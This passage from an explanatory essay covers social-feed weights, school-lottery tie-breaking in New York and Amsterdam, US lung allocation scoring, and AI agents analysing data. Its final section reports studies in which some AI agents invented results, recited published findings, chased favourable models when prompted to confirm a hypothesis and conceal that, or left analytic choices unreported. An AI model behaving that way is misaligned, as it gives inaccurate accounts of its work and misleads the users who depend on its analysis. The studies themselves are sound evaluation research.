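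Bier, who had left the company by then, replied that X no longer favours replies in this way. He agreed that the reply prediction had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that spread by making people angry, and said that the bonus for friends had cut ragebait roughly tenfold. He called the bonus a "15x boost", although adding 15 to a weight of 5 only quadruples it. The study's data come from 2024, so they can't confirm or refute his account of the 2026 system.

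The best recent evidence on lasting effects comes from an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues in *Nature*, described by Nature Asia (2026). X's algorithmic feed influenced users' political attitudes, and the influence lasted after the researchers removed the algorithm. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had little effect on their political views or on whom they followed. This may be because people keep following accounts that the algorithm introduced to them. If so, correcting a badly chosen weight may not undo its effects. The experiment compared whole feeds, though, so it can't show how long the effects of a single weight would last.

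Some researchers would rather give the choice to users. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes MySky, a tool that Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta built to let people on the social network Bluesky see and change how their feed works. A user who wants fewer arguments can change the weight of a reply without waiting for a company to do it, but anyone who never opens the settings will still get the weights the designers chose.

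## School places: how lotteries break ties

Many cities ask families to list the schools they want and use a program to assign the places. The program follows each school's priorities, such as a preference for applicants with a sibling there. When pupils with equal priority compete for too few places, a lottery decides among them. An official who asks for ties to be broken at random hasn't specified whether each pupil draws one number that counts at every school or a new number at each school, and the two versions can differ by a single line of code.

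### Deferred acceptance

The usual procedure is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. The program sends each pupil's application to the first school on their list. A school with too many applicants provisionally keeps those it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next school on their lists. That school compares the new applicants with the pupils it already holds, and may drop someone it kept earlier. The rounds continue until there are no more rejections, and only then do the places become final.

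A pupil therefore loses nothing by listing a popular school first. If that school rejects her, she competes for her second choice as if she had listed it first. Economists call the procedure strategy-proof because nobody can get a better place by misstating their preferences. The procedure also ensures that nobody loses a place to a pupil the school ranks lower.

For this to work, every school needs a complete ranking of its applicants, but priority rules rarely produce one. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of the research, calls priorities coarse. In Amsterdam, schools could favour siblings of current pupils, children of staff, and pupils from primary schools with the same teaching approach, but not children who lived nearby. As a result, most applicants to a popular school were tied.

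### One number or several

Suppose schools X and Y have one seat each and no priorities. Pupils a and c prefer X, and b prefers Y. Separate lotteries rank the pupils b, c, a at X and a, b, c at Y.

| Round | Who applies | X holds | Y holds | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and c to X, b to Y | c | b | a |
| 2 | a to Y | c | a | b |
| 3 | b to X | b | a | c |
| 4 | c to Y | b | a | c |

Pupil b is placed at X and pupil a at Y. Each has the other's first choice, so both would like to swap. But pupil c also wanted X and drew a better lottery number there than pupil a did. After a swap, pupil a would hold a place to which pupil c had the stronger claim, though only because of the lottery, since school X ranks the two equally.

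If every school uses the same lottery numbers and there are no priorities, deferred acceptance gives the same result as letting pupils choose in the order of their numbers. If the order is b, c, a, then b takes Y, c takes X and a gets neither. Nobody wants to trade with a pupil who chose later, since they could have taken that pupil's place. But a is now last at both schools, whereas the separate lottery at Y had put her first.

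If everyone lists both schools, a shared number gives an average of 1.67 pupils their first choice over all possible draws, and separate numbers give 1.33. One pupil misses out either way, so the shared number seems better in this case. With more schools, it has a disadvantage. A pupil who loses at her first choice has probably drawn a bad number, and in a shared lottery she keeps that number for every other school on her list. With separate lotteries, she draws again at the next school and may displace someone who was holding a first choice there. Separate numbers therefore deny some pupils their first choice but keep others from ending up at a school near the bottom of their list.

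### New York

New York City faced this decision in 2003–04, when it redesigned the system that assigned more than 90,000 pupils a year to its high schools. Its education officials thought a separate lottery number at each school would be fairer. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, who advised the city, argued for a single number, as they describe in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (2009). The officials changed their minds only after seeing both lotteries run on the lists families had submitted, because small examples and simulated data had not convinced them.

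The researchers later repeated the comparison with the lists of about 78,700 pupils from 2006–07. These are averages over 250 simulated draws.

| Place received | One shared number | Separate numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 32,105 | 29,850 |
| Second choice | 14,296 | 14,562 |
| Third choice | 9,279 | 9,860 |
| Fourth to seventh choice | 14,463 | 15,869 |
| Eighth to twelfth choice | 2,971 | 3,160 |
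| No place in the main round | 5,613 | 5,427 |

With the shared number, 2,255 more pupils got their first choice and 187 more got no place, or about 12 extra first choices for each extra pupil unplaced. New York let pupils list at most 12 schools, so a pupil with a bad number could be rejected by every school on their list. In the theoretical model in *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025), a shared number also gives more pupils their first choice, but pupils list every school and the lottery doesn't affect how many get a place.

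Even with a shared lottery number, schools' real priorities can leave pupils wanting to trade places. About 1,500 of the New York pupils could have moved to a school they preferred without harming anyone else or violating a school's real priorities. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues proved that no strategy-proof procedure can improve on deferred acceptance in this way, whichever lottery it uses. A city that wants those gains has to accept that some families will benefit from misstating their preferences.

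### Amsterdam

Until 2014, Amsterdam's pupils applied to one secondary school at a time, and those who lost its lottery had to choose from the places left over. In *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice* (2015), De Haan, Gautier and colleagues asked pupils who applied in 2013 which schools they preferred. About 8% of those bound for the pre-university track had not applied to their favourite school, often because they feared losing its lottery.

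The researchers then simulated deferred acceptance for all 1,923 pupils in this track. Only 64% had answered the survey, so the researchers gave each of the others the list of a pupil who had applied to the same school. They also extended short lists to ten schools. The results therefore depend partly on imputed lists.

| Place received | One shared number | Separate numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 89.2% | 83.3% |
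| Second choice | 6.4% | 13.8% |
| Third choice | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Fourth choice | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Fifth choice or lower | 0.8% | 0.1% |

With separate numbers, 6% of pupils could have swapped into a place they preferred without harming anyone else's placement, compared with almost none under a shared number. After seeing these results, the city's association of secondary schools, OSVO, unanimously chose separate numbers. According to de Haan and colleagues, it cared more about spreading the "pain" of the shortage more equally than about preventing unwanted placements that pupils could trade.

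The first real assignment took place in June 2015. Of 7,510 pupils, 1,949 missed their first choice. In *Simulatie analyse matching en plaatsing voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2015*, Gautier, de Haan and colleagues (2015) calculated that swaps among two or more pupils could have given 739 of them a school they preferred, including 614 who would have got their first choice.

OSVO did not allow swaps, arguing in a press release that they would bypass the waiting lists and let the strongest win (OSVO, 2015). According to *School choice in Amsterdam goes to court over tie-breaking* (2015), a lawyer and 32 other parents took OSVO to court to have it treat the first year as a trial and ban swaps only from the next.

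The judge ruled against the parents because swaps would harm pupils who stood higher on the waiting lists, and because allowing them even once would make the system unusable in later years. If families expect swaps, even pupils who don't want to go to a popular school have a reason to seek a place there, so they can trade it.

Suppose c in the earlier example prefers a third school, Z, to Y, but has drawn the best number at Y instead of the worst. With an honest list, c loses X to b as before and goes to Z. If c falsely lists Y second, c takes Y from a and can then trade it with b for X. This leaves a with neither X nor Y.

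The political dispute continued after the ruling. On 29 October, OSVO decided to return to a lottery for one school at a time and to use deferred acceptance only for the 500 or so pupils expected to lose it. A group of parents objected, arguing in *Geen loting, maar aangepaste matching voor middelbare scholen in Amsterdam* (2015) for keeping deferred acceptance but giving each pupil a single lottery number. Their petition had 1,200 signatures by 11 November, and a broad majority of the city council agreed with them.

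OSVO gave in on 27 November, acknowledging in its announcement that more children would get their first choice but more would also be placed at schools much lower on their lists (reproduced in *Amsterdam school choice*, 2015). The 2016 assignment used the shared number, as Gautier, de Haan and colleagues confirm in *Eerste analyse matching en loting vo Amsterdam 2016* (2016). The city still uses this method, according to the University of Amsterdam's *How can algorithms allocate school places fairly* (2026).

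### More first choices or fewer bad placements

Gautier and colleagues also ran both lotteries 1,000 times on the lists pupils submitted in 2015. They added a compromise in which each pupil gets one number for each group of similar schools.

| Pupils placed in | Separate numbers | One number per group of schools | One shared number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their first choice | 73.6% | 77.7% | 82.0% |
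| Their top three | 94.7% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Their top five | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.4% |

Switching from separate lottery numbers to a shared one gives about 630 more pupils their first choice and puts about 80 more outside their top five. The share of pupils the program places at random because every school on their list is full rises from 0.9% to 1.6%. The effects are largest in the pre-university track, where the share of pupils who get their first choice rises from 62.1% to 80.5% and the share placed outside their top five rises from 1.6% to 3.7%. In the lowest vocational tracks, most pupils get their first choice anyway and the lottery makes almost no difference.

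Average satisfaction is nearly the same whether pupils have one shared lottery number or separate ones. In the 2013 survey, pupils gave their favourite school 100 points and scored the others against it. The simulated placements averaged 93.8 points with a shared number and 93.4 with separate ones. Switching between the two also had no measurable effect on the gap between pupils from poorer neighbourhoods and the rest. In lecture slides titled *Schoolkeuze*, van der Klaauw, one of the economists who studied the Amsterdam system, lists both the most first choices and the fewest placements outside the top five as possible goals. So a city has to decide how many more first choices justify placing one more child at a school she ranked sixth or didn't list.

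New York and Amsterdam had similar evidence about this trade-off but initially made opposite choices. Amsterdam reversed its decision mainly because families could see swaps that would have helped them but could not make them. Losing a lottery is easier to accept than knowing a classmate who has the place you want and wants yours. The pupils who do badly under a shared number are less visible as a group because none of them can point to someone willing to swap.

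The University of Amsterdam describes research by Tasnim on another method, rank-minimising assignment, which tries to place pupils as high on their lists as possible overall. It can improve on the city's results, but an applicant who knows only which schools are popular may gain by changing her list. Families with more information or confidence would then have an advantage.

### What counts as a tie

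Before a lottery can break ties, someone must decide which differences between applicants matter. If Amsterdam let schools favour children who live nearby, far fewer pupils would tie, and families near popular schools would gain. A school that ranks pupils by exam marks has few ties, but some of the differences in marks may be due to chance.

Leaderboards for AI agents have the same weakness, because they rank systems by exact scores even when the gaps are tiny. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examines a leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two submissions had each solved 79.2% of the tasks and a third had solved 78.8%, a difference of two tasks.

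Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten. He recalculated the scores weighting each project equally, because some projects supply many more tasks than others, and resampled the tasks to see how much the gaps could vary by chance. He counted a gap as a stable lead only if it was at least two percentage points, its 95% interval excluded zero, and it did not depend too heavily on the reweighting.

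Only five of the 45 pairs passed. One pair failed because reweighting changed the result too much, and the other 39 had gaps that were too small or too uncertain. When Huang used a stricter test that corrects for making 45 comparisons, no pair could be separated. Close rankings were more reliable on AgentRewardBench, a set of web-browsing tasks, where four of six pairs were stable.

Testing on more tasks would separate some of the tied agents, but those one point apart would still tie because the margin is two points. Huang chose that margin for cases where nobody has said how large a difference would matter in practice. A company choosing between two agents might care about a half-point difference if each failure is expensive, or ignore a five-point difference if the lower-scoring agent costs a tenth as much.

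A margin also doesn't produce a ranking by itself. Suppose a school treats exam marks less than two points apart as tied, and three pupils score 70, 71.5 and 73. The second pupil ties with both of the others, but the third beats the first. If the school draws lots for each tie, the first could beat the second and the second could beat the third, leaving no consistent order. The school could avoid this by grouping marks into bands, such as 70 to 71.9 and 72 to 73.9. The second pupil would then draw lots with the first and lose to the third, although her mark is equally far from both. If one band ran from 71.5 to 73.4 instead, she would draw lots with the third and beat the first.

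## Lung transplants: weights chosen by public consultation

The US system for allocating donor lungs scores patients to four decimal places, so ties almost never occur and a gap of 0.0001 points can decide who gets the first offer. If two patients tie, the one who joined the waiting list earlier comes first. In 2024, hospitals added 3,710 candidates to the list and surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*.

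The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the lung transplant waiting list under the supervision of a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). It publishes all its weights, which social media companies rarely do, and it asked patients, doctors and the public to help choose them.

### How the score works

Until 2023, a program sorted the candidates for each donor's lungs into 36 groups by age, blood type, distance and other factors, and ranked people only within their group. Miller and Alcorn (2021) point out in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* that a very urgent patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could therefore rank below a much less urgent one at 249.

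On 9 March 2023, the OPTN replaced the groups with one composite score. Each component of the score has a rating scale that converts a fact about the candidate into a percentage, and the score is the weighted sum of these percentages.

| Component | Rating scale | Weight in 2023 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | Curve, steepest for the sickest | 25 | 23.61 |
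| Survival in the five years after a transplant | Straight line | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | Curve based on the share of donors ruled out | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies against donor tissue | Same | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | Same | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when listed | All or nothing | 20 | 18.89 |
| Donated an organ in the past | All or nothing | 5 | 4.72 |
| Distance from the donor | Falls with distance | 10 | 15 |

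HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* gives the formula for urgency, where d is the number of days in the coming year that the patient would probably live without a transplant:

rating = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

Suppose type O lungs become available and two adults could accept them. One has blood type O and is 700 nautical miles away, and the other has type A and is 40 miles away. Half of all donors are the wrong size for each of them, and neither has relevant antibodies or has donated an organ.

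| Current points | Type O candidate | Type A candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (200 and 240 days) | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Survival after a transplant (1,400 of 1,826 days) | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Blood type | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Height | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Distance | 8.3 | 14.8 |
| Total | 34.7 | 35.6 |

The type A candidate gets the first offer because of distance, although the type O candidate is sicker and harder to match.

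### How answers became weights

The old system had no explicit weights, but Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) inferred implicit ones from past rankings in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*. For lungs from adult donors, distance accounted for 81% of the ranking and medical priority for 10%.

The OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process to choose new weights. In this method, developed by Thomas Saaty, people compare goals two at a time and state how much more one matters than the other. If someone says that urgency and post-transplant survival matter equally, and that each matters three times as much as distance, the weights must be in the ratio 3:3:1, or 43%, 43% and 14%.

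A person's answers often contradict each other. If the same person says that survival matters five times as much as distance, no set of weights fits all three answers. A common solution is to take the geometric mean of each goal's ratios (including a 1 for the goal compared with itself) and rescale the results so they total 100%. This gives 41% for urgency, 48% for survival and 11% for distance.

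In 2020, 196 people completed the exercise. An OPTN (2020) meeting summary records that 44% worked at transplant hospitals, 31% were patients and 9% worked for organ procurement organizations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals. Participants generally gave high priority to children, both kinds of survival and patients who are hard to match. Except for the procurement staff, they cared less about efficient placement and past donors. A presentation from Optum Health Education (2022) divides the answers among six groups of 8 to 81 people, so a few people could have shifted the results for the smallest groups.

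The OPTN's Lung Transplantation Committee followed several of the answers closely. It gave 25% to each kind of survival, 20% to children and 10% to distance. Participants had favoured about 12% for past donors, but the committee chose 5% because such patients rarely need lungs and a higher weight would have taken points from other goals. It gave 15% to blood type, antibodies and height combined. Miller and Alcorn report that participants gave these biological factors about 40%, but the other figures they report add up to 92%, leaving only 8%.

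The committee also tested possible weights in simulations of the waiting list. In the simulations, 435 people died on the list under the old rules and 260 died when urgency and survival after a transplant had equal weight. Counting urgency twice as much as survival cut deaths on the list to 231, but raised the share of recipients who died within two years of their transplant from 23.4% to 23.7%. The committee chose equal weights because they gave the best combined survival.

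Some commenters wanted less weight on survival after a transplant because it is hard to predict. On the 0.5-to-1 scale used for the hospital models, the prediction of five-year survival scores only 0.593. The committee kept the weight at 25% to balance patients' need for a transplant against the benefit they would get from it.

The full proposal received 237 public comments in 2021, and fewer than 1% of respondents opposed it. The OPTN had asked specifically about the weights, exceptions, patients who need several organs, and decimal places. The committee changed only one of these, the number of decimal places.

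### Half a point for blood type O

Patients with type O blood can generally accept lungs only from type O donors, who make up about half of all donors. Patients with any other blood type can accept type O lungs too. The old rules protected type O patients by generally offering lungs first to people with the same blood type as the donor. The 2023 score replaced this protection with points:

rating = (100^p − 1) / 99

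Here p is the share of donors ruled out. For type O, p is 0.5 and the rating is 9.1%, which gives 0.455 of a possible 5 points. Type A candidates got 0.0455 points. Miller and Alcorn had disclosed that type O candidates would receive less than 50% of the available points, but few readers would have taken this to mean 9%.

Swanner (2023) reports in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* that type O candidates consistently made up about half of the waiting list after the launch.

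| | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants for type O patients | 308 | 276 |
| Their share of all transplants | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| Share of type O lungs that went to type O patients | 86.3% | 67.5% |

The committee's monitoring plan included transplants by blood type, so it saw the decline in its first report in July 2023. Staff at transplant programs were also seeing more type O patients waiting. The simulations run by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients had predicted the opposite. Registry staff found that the simulation software had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type.

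The OPTN held a two-week consultation and expected to introduce corrected points on 27 September, according to its *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023). The corrected points give type O candidates the full 5 points, type B candidates 2.2382 and type A candidates 0.3032. In the example, the type O candidate would have ranked below the type A candidate under the original points, by 31.4 to 31.8, but above them under the corrected points, by 35.9 to 32.0.

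The weight for blood type was 5 both before and after the correction. The main fault was in the rating scale, because the original curve would have required a weight of 55 to give type O candidates 5 points. The simulation error was a bug, since the rules already barred most incompatible transplants. It hid the fault in the scale and led the committee to reject extra priority for type O candidates.

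The curve worked as intended. Its designers used the same one for blood type, antibodies and height so that anyone who could accept half of all donors would get the same points, whatever the reason. Miller and Alcorn wrote that this turned an ethical question into one of "objective and measurable medical criteria". But the share of suitable donors doesn't measure how many other patients compete for those donors' lungs, and type O candidates compete with candidates of every blood type. The correction also abandoned the principle of equal points, since a type O candidate got 5 points while a patient whose antibodies rule out half of all donors still got only 0.45.

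Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, found that the transplant rate for type O candidates rose by 29% after the correction, from 40% to 52% of the pre-correction rate for comparable type A candidates. It was still the lowest of any blood type. They estimated that using the corrected points from the start would have given type O candidates about 58 more transplants and prevented 4.6 of their deaths, but would have led to 4.8 more deaths among type A and B candidates. If that estimate is right, the case for the correction rests on fairness between blood types, since it didn't save more lives overall.

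The correction also had side effects. Differences in transplant rates between short and tall candidates narrowed, although nobody had changed the points for height. The median distance between donor and recipient hospitals rose from 379 to 417 nautical miles in the first three months, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*. MLO's *Proposed scoring system may enhance equity in organ transplantation* (2024) describes a proposal by researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University to score blood type and height together, based on how many lungs would suit each combination.

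### Who took part, and what they could foresee

The 196 participants were volunteers, and transplant hospital staff outnumbered patients. They may not have represented the thousands of people who need lungs, let alone the wider public. Miller and Alcorn reply that the exercise involved more patients than most OPTN proposals and let them contribute without first becoming medical experts. The OPTN had advertised the exercise through patient groups and regional meetings. It also published an online tool that showed how different weights would reorder sample lists of candidates. Alcorn later wrote that the OPTN had learned from each such exercise and adjusted how it used the results.

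A more representative group might have chosen different weights, but probably wouldn't have prevented the harm to type O candidates. If the committee had given biology 40% and divided it equally among the three factors, type O candidates would still have received only 1.2 points on the original curve. Participants said how much biology should matter, which doesn't determine how steeply the points should rise. The committee's experts misjudged the curve even with a simulation to help them, so participants could hardly have foreseen its effect.

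### Missing and expired test results

Hospitals must update most of a candidate's clinical data every six months. When certain values are missing, expired or outside the accepted range, OPTN policy requires the program to substitute another value. The rule comes from the previous lung score, for which OPTN (2015) defined two types of substitute. A "normal" value is one that a healthy person would probably have, and a "least beneficial" value is the one that gives the candidate the lowest score.

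According to the instructions for the current registration form, *Adult Lung Candidate Listing Registration*, the program uses a body mass index of 100 if height or weight is missing, equivalent to 289 kg for someone 1.70 metres tall. If the measurements have expired, it uses the least beneficial values.

This missing-data rule favours patients whose hospitals keep their records up to date. It discourages hospitals from leaving an alarming result on file after a patient has improved, but a patient can lose priority because her hospital failed to update her record. If a substitute value raises her predicted survival without a transplant from 100 to 200 days, her urgency points fall from 9.2 to 3.2, a larger loss than the 4.7 points a candidate can get for blood type. The OPTN exempts measurements that require a heart catheter, which hospitals need not repeat every six months because the procedure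 carries risks.

The committee used averages instead of penalties for children under 12. The usual prediction of survival after a transplant is unreliable at that age, so every child gets the same points for it. Urgency points depend on which of two priority levels the child is in. The sicker group started with only 1.9 of the 25 points, while a teenager could get all 25. Commenters objected, but the committee kept the rule because its simulations predicted fewer deaths in both age groups.

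The averages for young children therefore received public scrutiny, but the substitutes for missing or expired results probably received much less. People could comment on any part of the 2021 proposal, but the OPTN asked no specific questions about these substitutes. The contents list of OPTN's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* has a heading for the update schedule but none for the substitutes.

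### More points for distance

The composite score seems to have reduced deaths on the waiting list. RT, a respiratory care magazine, reports that the most urgent 5% of patients were three times less likely to die waiting than under the pre-2017 system, although that comparison also includes the effect of a 2017 change to the distance rules. But in October 2025, HRSA reported that procurement organizations had been offering lungs out of ranked order more often since the score was introduced.

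In response, the OPTN board took emergency action on 20 November 2025. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (OPTN, 2025) explains that the board raised the weight for distance from 10 to 15 and cut every other weight by about 6%. The board expected that shorter journeys and fewer hospitals near the top of each list would make the ranking easier to follow. The change took effect on 7 May 2026.

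The board also replaced the rating scale for distance, and for some patients this change matters more than the new weight. Under the old scale, the type O candidate in the example lost 2.1 points to the type A candidate for being 700 miles away instead of 40. The new weight alone would have increased the loss to 3.1 points and left the type O candidate in first place. With the new scale as well, the loss is 6.5 points and the type A candidate comes first.

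Patient groups and doctors who wanted the board to reverse the change said the Lung Transplantation Committee had unanimously advised against it. In a letter to HRSA and the OPTN, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) asked why the board had overridden its experts and argued that the problem of out-of-order offers had largely resolved itself. If so, the case for the new weights is weaker, and any effect they have on those offers will be harder to detect.

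The public could comment only after the board's vote. In May 2026, people responding to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* warned that the change could increase deaths among high-risk patients. One commenter, Neeraj Sinha, argued that a six-month wait between the vote and the launch showed there had been no emergency. Sinha also noted that no published analysis had examined how the 2023 launch, the correction and the new weights together affect type O candidates. The emergency change expires after 12 months unless the board replaces it or makes it permanent.

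## AI agents that analyse data: choices made without telling the user

The OPTN spent about three years settling the first composite score for lung patients and received hundreds of public comments. An AI agent analysing a dataset can make a dozen or more comparable choices in 15 minutes, and its user learns only about those it reports. Agents are cheap enough to run that researchers can give hundreds of them the same task and keep all the code. Researchers can then measure how much the choices vary and how many the agents leave out of their reports.

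### Five thousand analyses of three questions

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses of three datasets by AI agents. For each analysis, an agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It then decided how to clean the data, handle missing values and build a statistical model, and had to state whether the data supported the hypothesis. The hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones, that programmers take longer when they use AI, and that the link between people's stated ideology and the policies they favour is stronger among those who watch more television news. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

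Human researchers had already disagreed about the football data. In a project published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave it to 29 teams, of which 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

In pilot runs, some agents invented their results and others repeated the published findings from memory. Bertran and colleagues therefore added an auditor, which was another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It read the full record of each run, including the code and its output, and scored the run on 13 criteria, such as whether the agent had estimated the right quantity and whether the conclusion followed from the estimate. It then gave an overall verdict, and about 67% of runs passed.

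The researchers also varied the agent's persona, which is the part of the prompt that describes its role and attitude.

| Persona | What the prompt added | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 23% |
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Believing | Assume that the hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
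| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, by any means, without mentioning this in the report | 57% |

The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the last persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 points for the programming question. The difference between the sceptical and believing personas was small by comparison.

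The auditor rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs, which narrowed these gaps but did not close them. The approved analyses of the television data still found effects ranging from negative to positive. They differed in how many other variables they controlled for, which type of regression they used and how they combined survey years. The auditor could see in the record when an agent had tried many models and kept the most favourable, but someone who receives only the final report cannot.

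A fuller specification seems to help. When the researchers gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football project, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's own. This was only one team, though, and another team's description might have left more choices to the agents.

### What the reports leave out

The confirmation-seeking personas were told to hide their instructions only in the last case, and every prompt required the agent to document its methodological choices, including how it handled missing data. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, checked how well agents documented their choices. Their tool uses language models to separate the lines of each script that reflect a decision from those that don't, such as lines that load a file or draw a chart. It then divides the written report into claims and links each decision to the claims that describe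 it, classifying a decision as silent if no claim matches it.

The tool also groups decisions that do the same thing in different words, and puts rival options under one question. Two options are rivals if a competent analyst could not use both in the same script. Balaji and colleagues applied the tool to 204 of the football analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 19 scripts from the human teams. The tool found 3,946 decisions, or about 18 per analysis, which answered 317 different questions. Of the most common questions, 60% had no counterpart in Bertran and colleagues' list of choices, so an auditor using only that list would have missed them.

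Between 7% and 9% of the decisions were silent, or one or two in a typical analysis. Using Claude Sonnet instead of Claude Opus to read the scripts and reports roughly doubled that figure, and the researchers don't yet know which model's reading is more accurate.

The silent rate understates how many decisions a user misses when they see only the report, probably because some descriptions are vague. These can be matched to a line of code but don't tell a reader without the code what the agent did. From the prose alone, the tool recovered about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. When a report mentioned a decision, it agreed with the code 92% of the time for agents and 85% for people. Agents therefore seem to document their work at least as well as researchers do, although 19 human scripts are too few for a firm comparison.

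Balaji and colleagues then estimated how much each choice contributed to the agents' verdicts on referee bias. Together, the choices explained 49% of the variation in verdicts, or 29% when the researchers tested their statistical model on analyses they had not used to fit it. The largest share, about 11 percentage points, came from the method of calculating standard errors, which measure how far an estimate could be off by chance.

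An invented example shows how such a choice can change the conclusion. Suppose an agent finds that dark-skinned players receive four extra red cards per 10,000 player-referee pairings. If it treats every pairing as independent, the standard error might be 1.5. The estimate is then 2.7 standard errors from zero, past the usual threshold of about two, and the agent reports bias. If it accounts for the same player appearing in many pairings, the standard error might rise to 2.5. The same estimate is then only 1.6 standard errors from zero, and the agent reports no significant evidence of bias.

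How agents handled players with no skin-tone rating accounted for about four points, and how they treated the middle category of skin tone, which fits neither "light" nor "dark", accounted for 2.5 points. The evidence is stronger for the middle category, since a link that close would arise by chance about three times in 1,000, compared with about four in 100 for missing ratings. The researchers examined 36 choices, so one or two would look as important as missing ratings by luck. These links may not be causal, because agents that make one choice also tend to make certain others.

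Published research has similar omissions. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, used agents to list and run defensible alternatives to the analyses in ten studies from a leading management journal. The published papers mostly did not mention the choices most able to overturn their conclusions. In five of the ten papers, the data did not support an explicit claim that the result was robust.

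Undocumented choices also make an analysis harder to repeat. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked agents to reproduce a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy. One survey used the value 999,996 for people who had not answered a question about household income. The published study did not document how this value was handled, or three other choices about the sample. The agents filled these gaps differently from run to run, which changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people. When the researchers supplied the original code, the agents reproduced every figure except one that the study had misprinted.

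### Chance and habit

An agent's choice can vary by chance between runs, reflect a consistent tendency of the model, or depend on the user's wording. All three happen, but chance alone explains only a small part of what these experiments found.

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, come closest to isolating the effect of chance. They asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to work out how often government departments in New Brunswick, Canada, reappointed people, and whether the rate was related to the number of appointments. They ran the task 480 times, ten for each combination of model, prompt format and randomness setting. Runs with identical settings could give different estimates, even with randomness set to zero.

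Many of the differences arose during data preparation. When two of a person's records had the same date, the sorting method determined which one counted as their first appointment. Some scripts kept records with no department name and others dropped them. The instructions, written the way a manager might brief a junior analyst, didn't specify how to handle either case. The estimated relationship varied in size and even direction, but in most runs it was too weak to be significant, so most users would have reached the same conclusion. The estimates also fell into distinct clusters, which suggests that the models were choosing among a few standard ways of analysing the data.

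Different models prefer different methods of analysis. In another experiment, Gao and Xiao had 100 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6 test six hypotheses about trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. For the growth in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. Both measures are reasonable, but when a fund's price rises, the dollar value traded can grow while the number of shares traded falls. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than a quarter of a percentage point.

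Each model consistently chose particular measures, so a user who picks a model also picks some of the methods. Reviews by other agents barely changed how much the agents disagreed. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports sharply reduced disagreement, but mainly because they copied what they saw. Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence that they have found the best method.

Language models also show habits in tasks that few people would call analysis. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 100 people in the United States with those of six language models on 30 such tasks, running each model 100 times. On 21 of the tasks, every model's answers differed significantly from the people's.

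| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy fruit from a farmers' market for $50 or a chain store for $45 | 76% chose the market | Claude always did, the other five at most 5% of the time |
| Buy a battery for $12.50 from a shop that sells customer data, or for $15 from one that doesn't | 70% paid more | All six always paid more |
| Add a tip to a restaurant bill | 19.1% on average | From 9.0% (GPT-3.5) to 18.9% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
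| Split ten students into two study groups, given their test scores | Groups differed by 6.2 points on average | 4.6 points for GPT-4o, 17.2 to 28.0 for the others |

The study-group task is a small example of an incomplete specification that affects other people. Five of the models usually grouped strong students together and weak students together, although nobody had asked for groups by ability. A teacher might want that, but most people in the study mixed abilities within groups.

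The models' uniformity may matter more than how far their choices were from the average person's. People disagreed about whether privacy was worth an extra $2.50, but every model paid it every time. If millions of people delegate such purchases, one default will replace their differing judgments. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro ever asked what the user wanted, and only occasionally, about the size of the tip or an interest in particular shares. No model gave an obvious warning that a task involved a value judgment.

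These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the specific preferences are probably out of date. In the tasks with a list of options, reordering the list also substantially changed what the models chose, though it never brought their choices into line with the people's. A preference that is consistent under one wording therefore may not reflect a value.

### How far a prompt can steer the result

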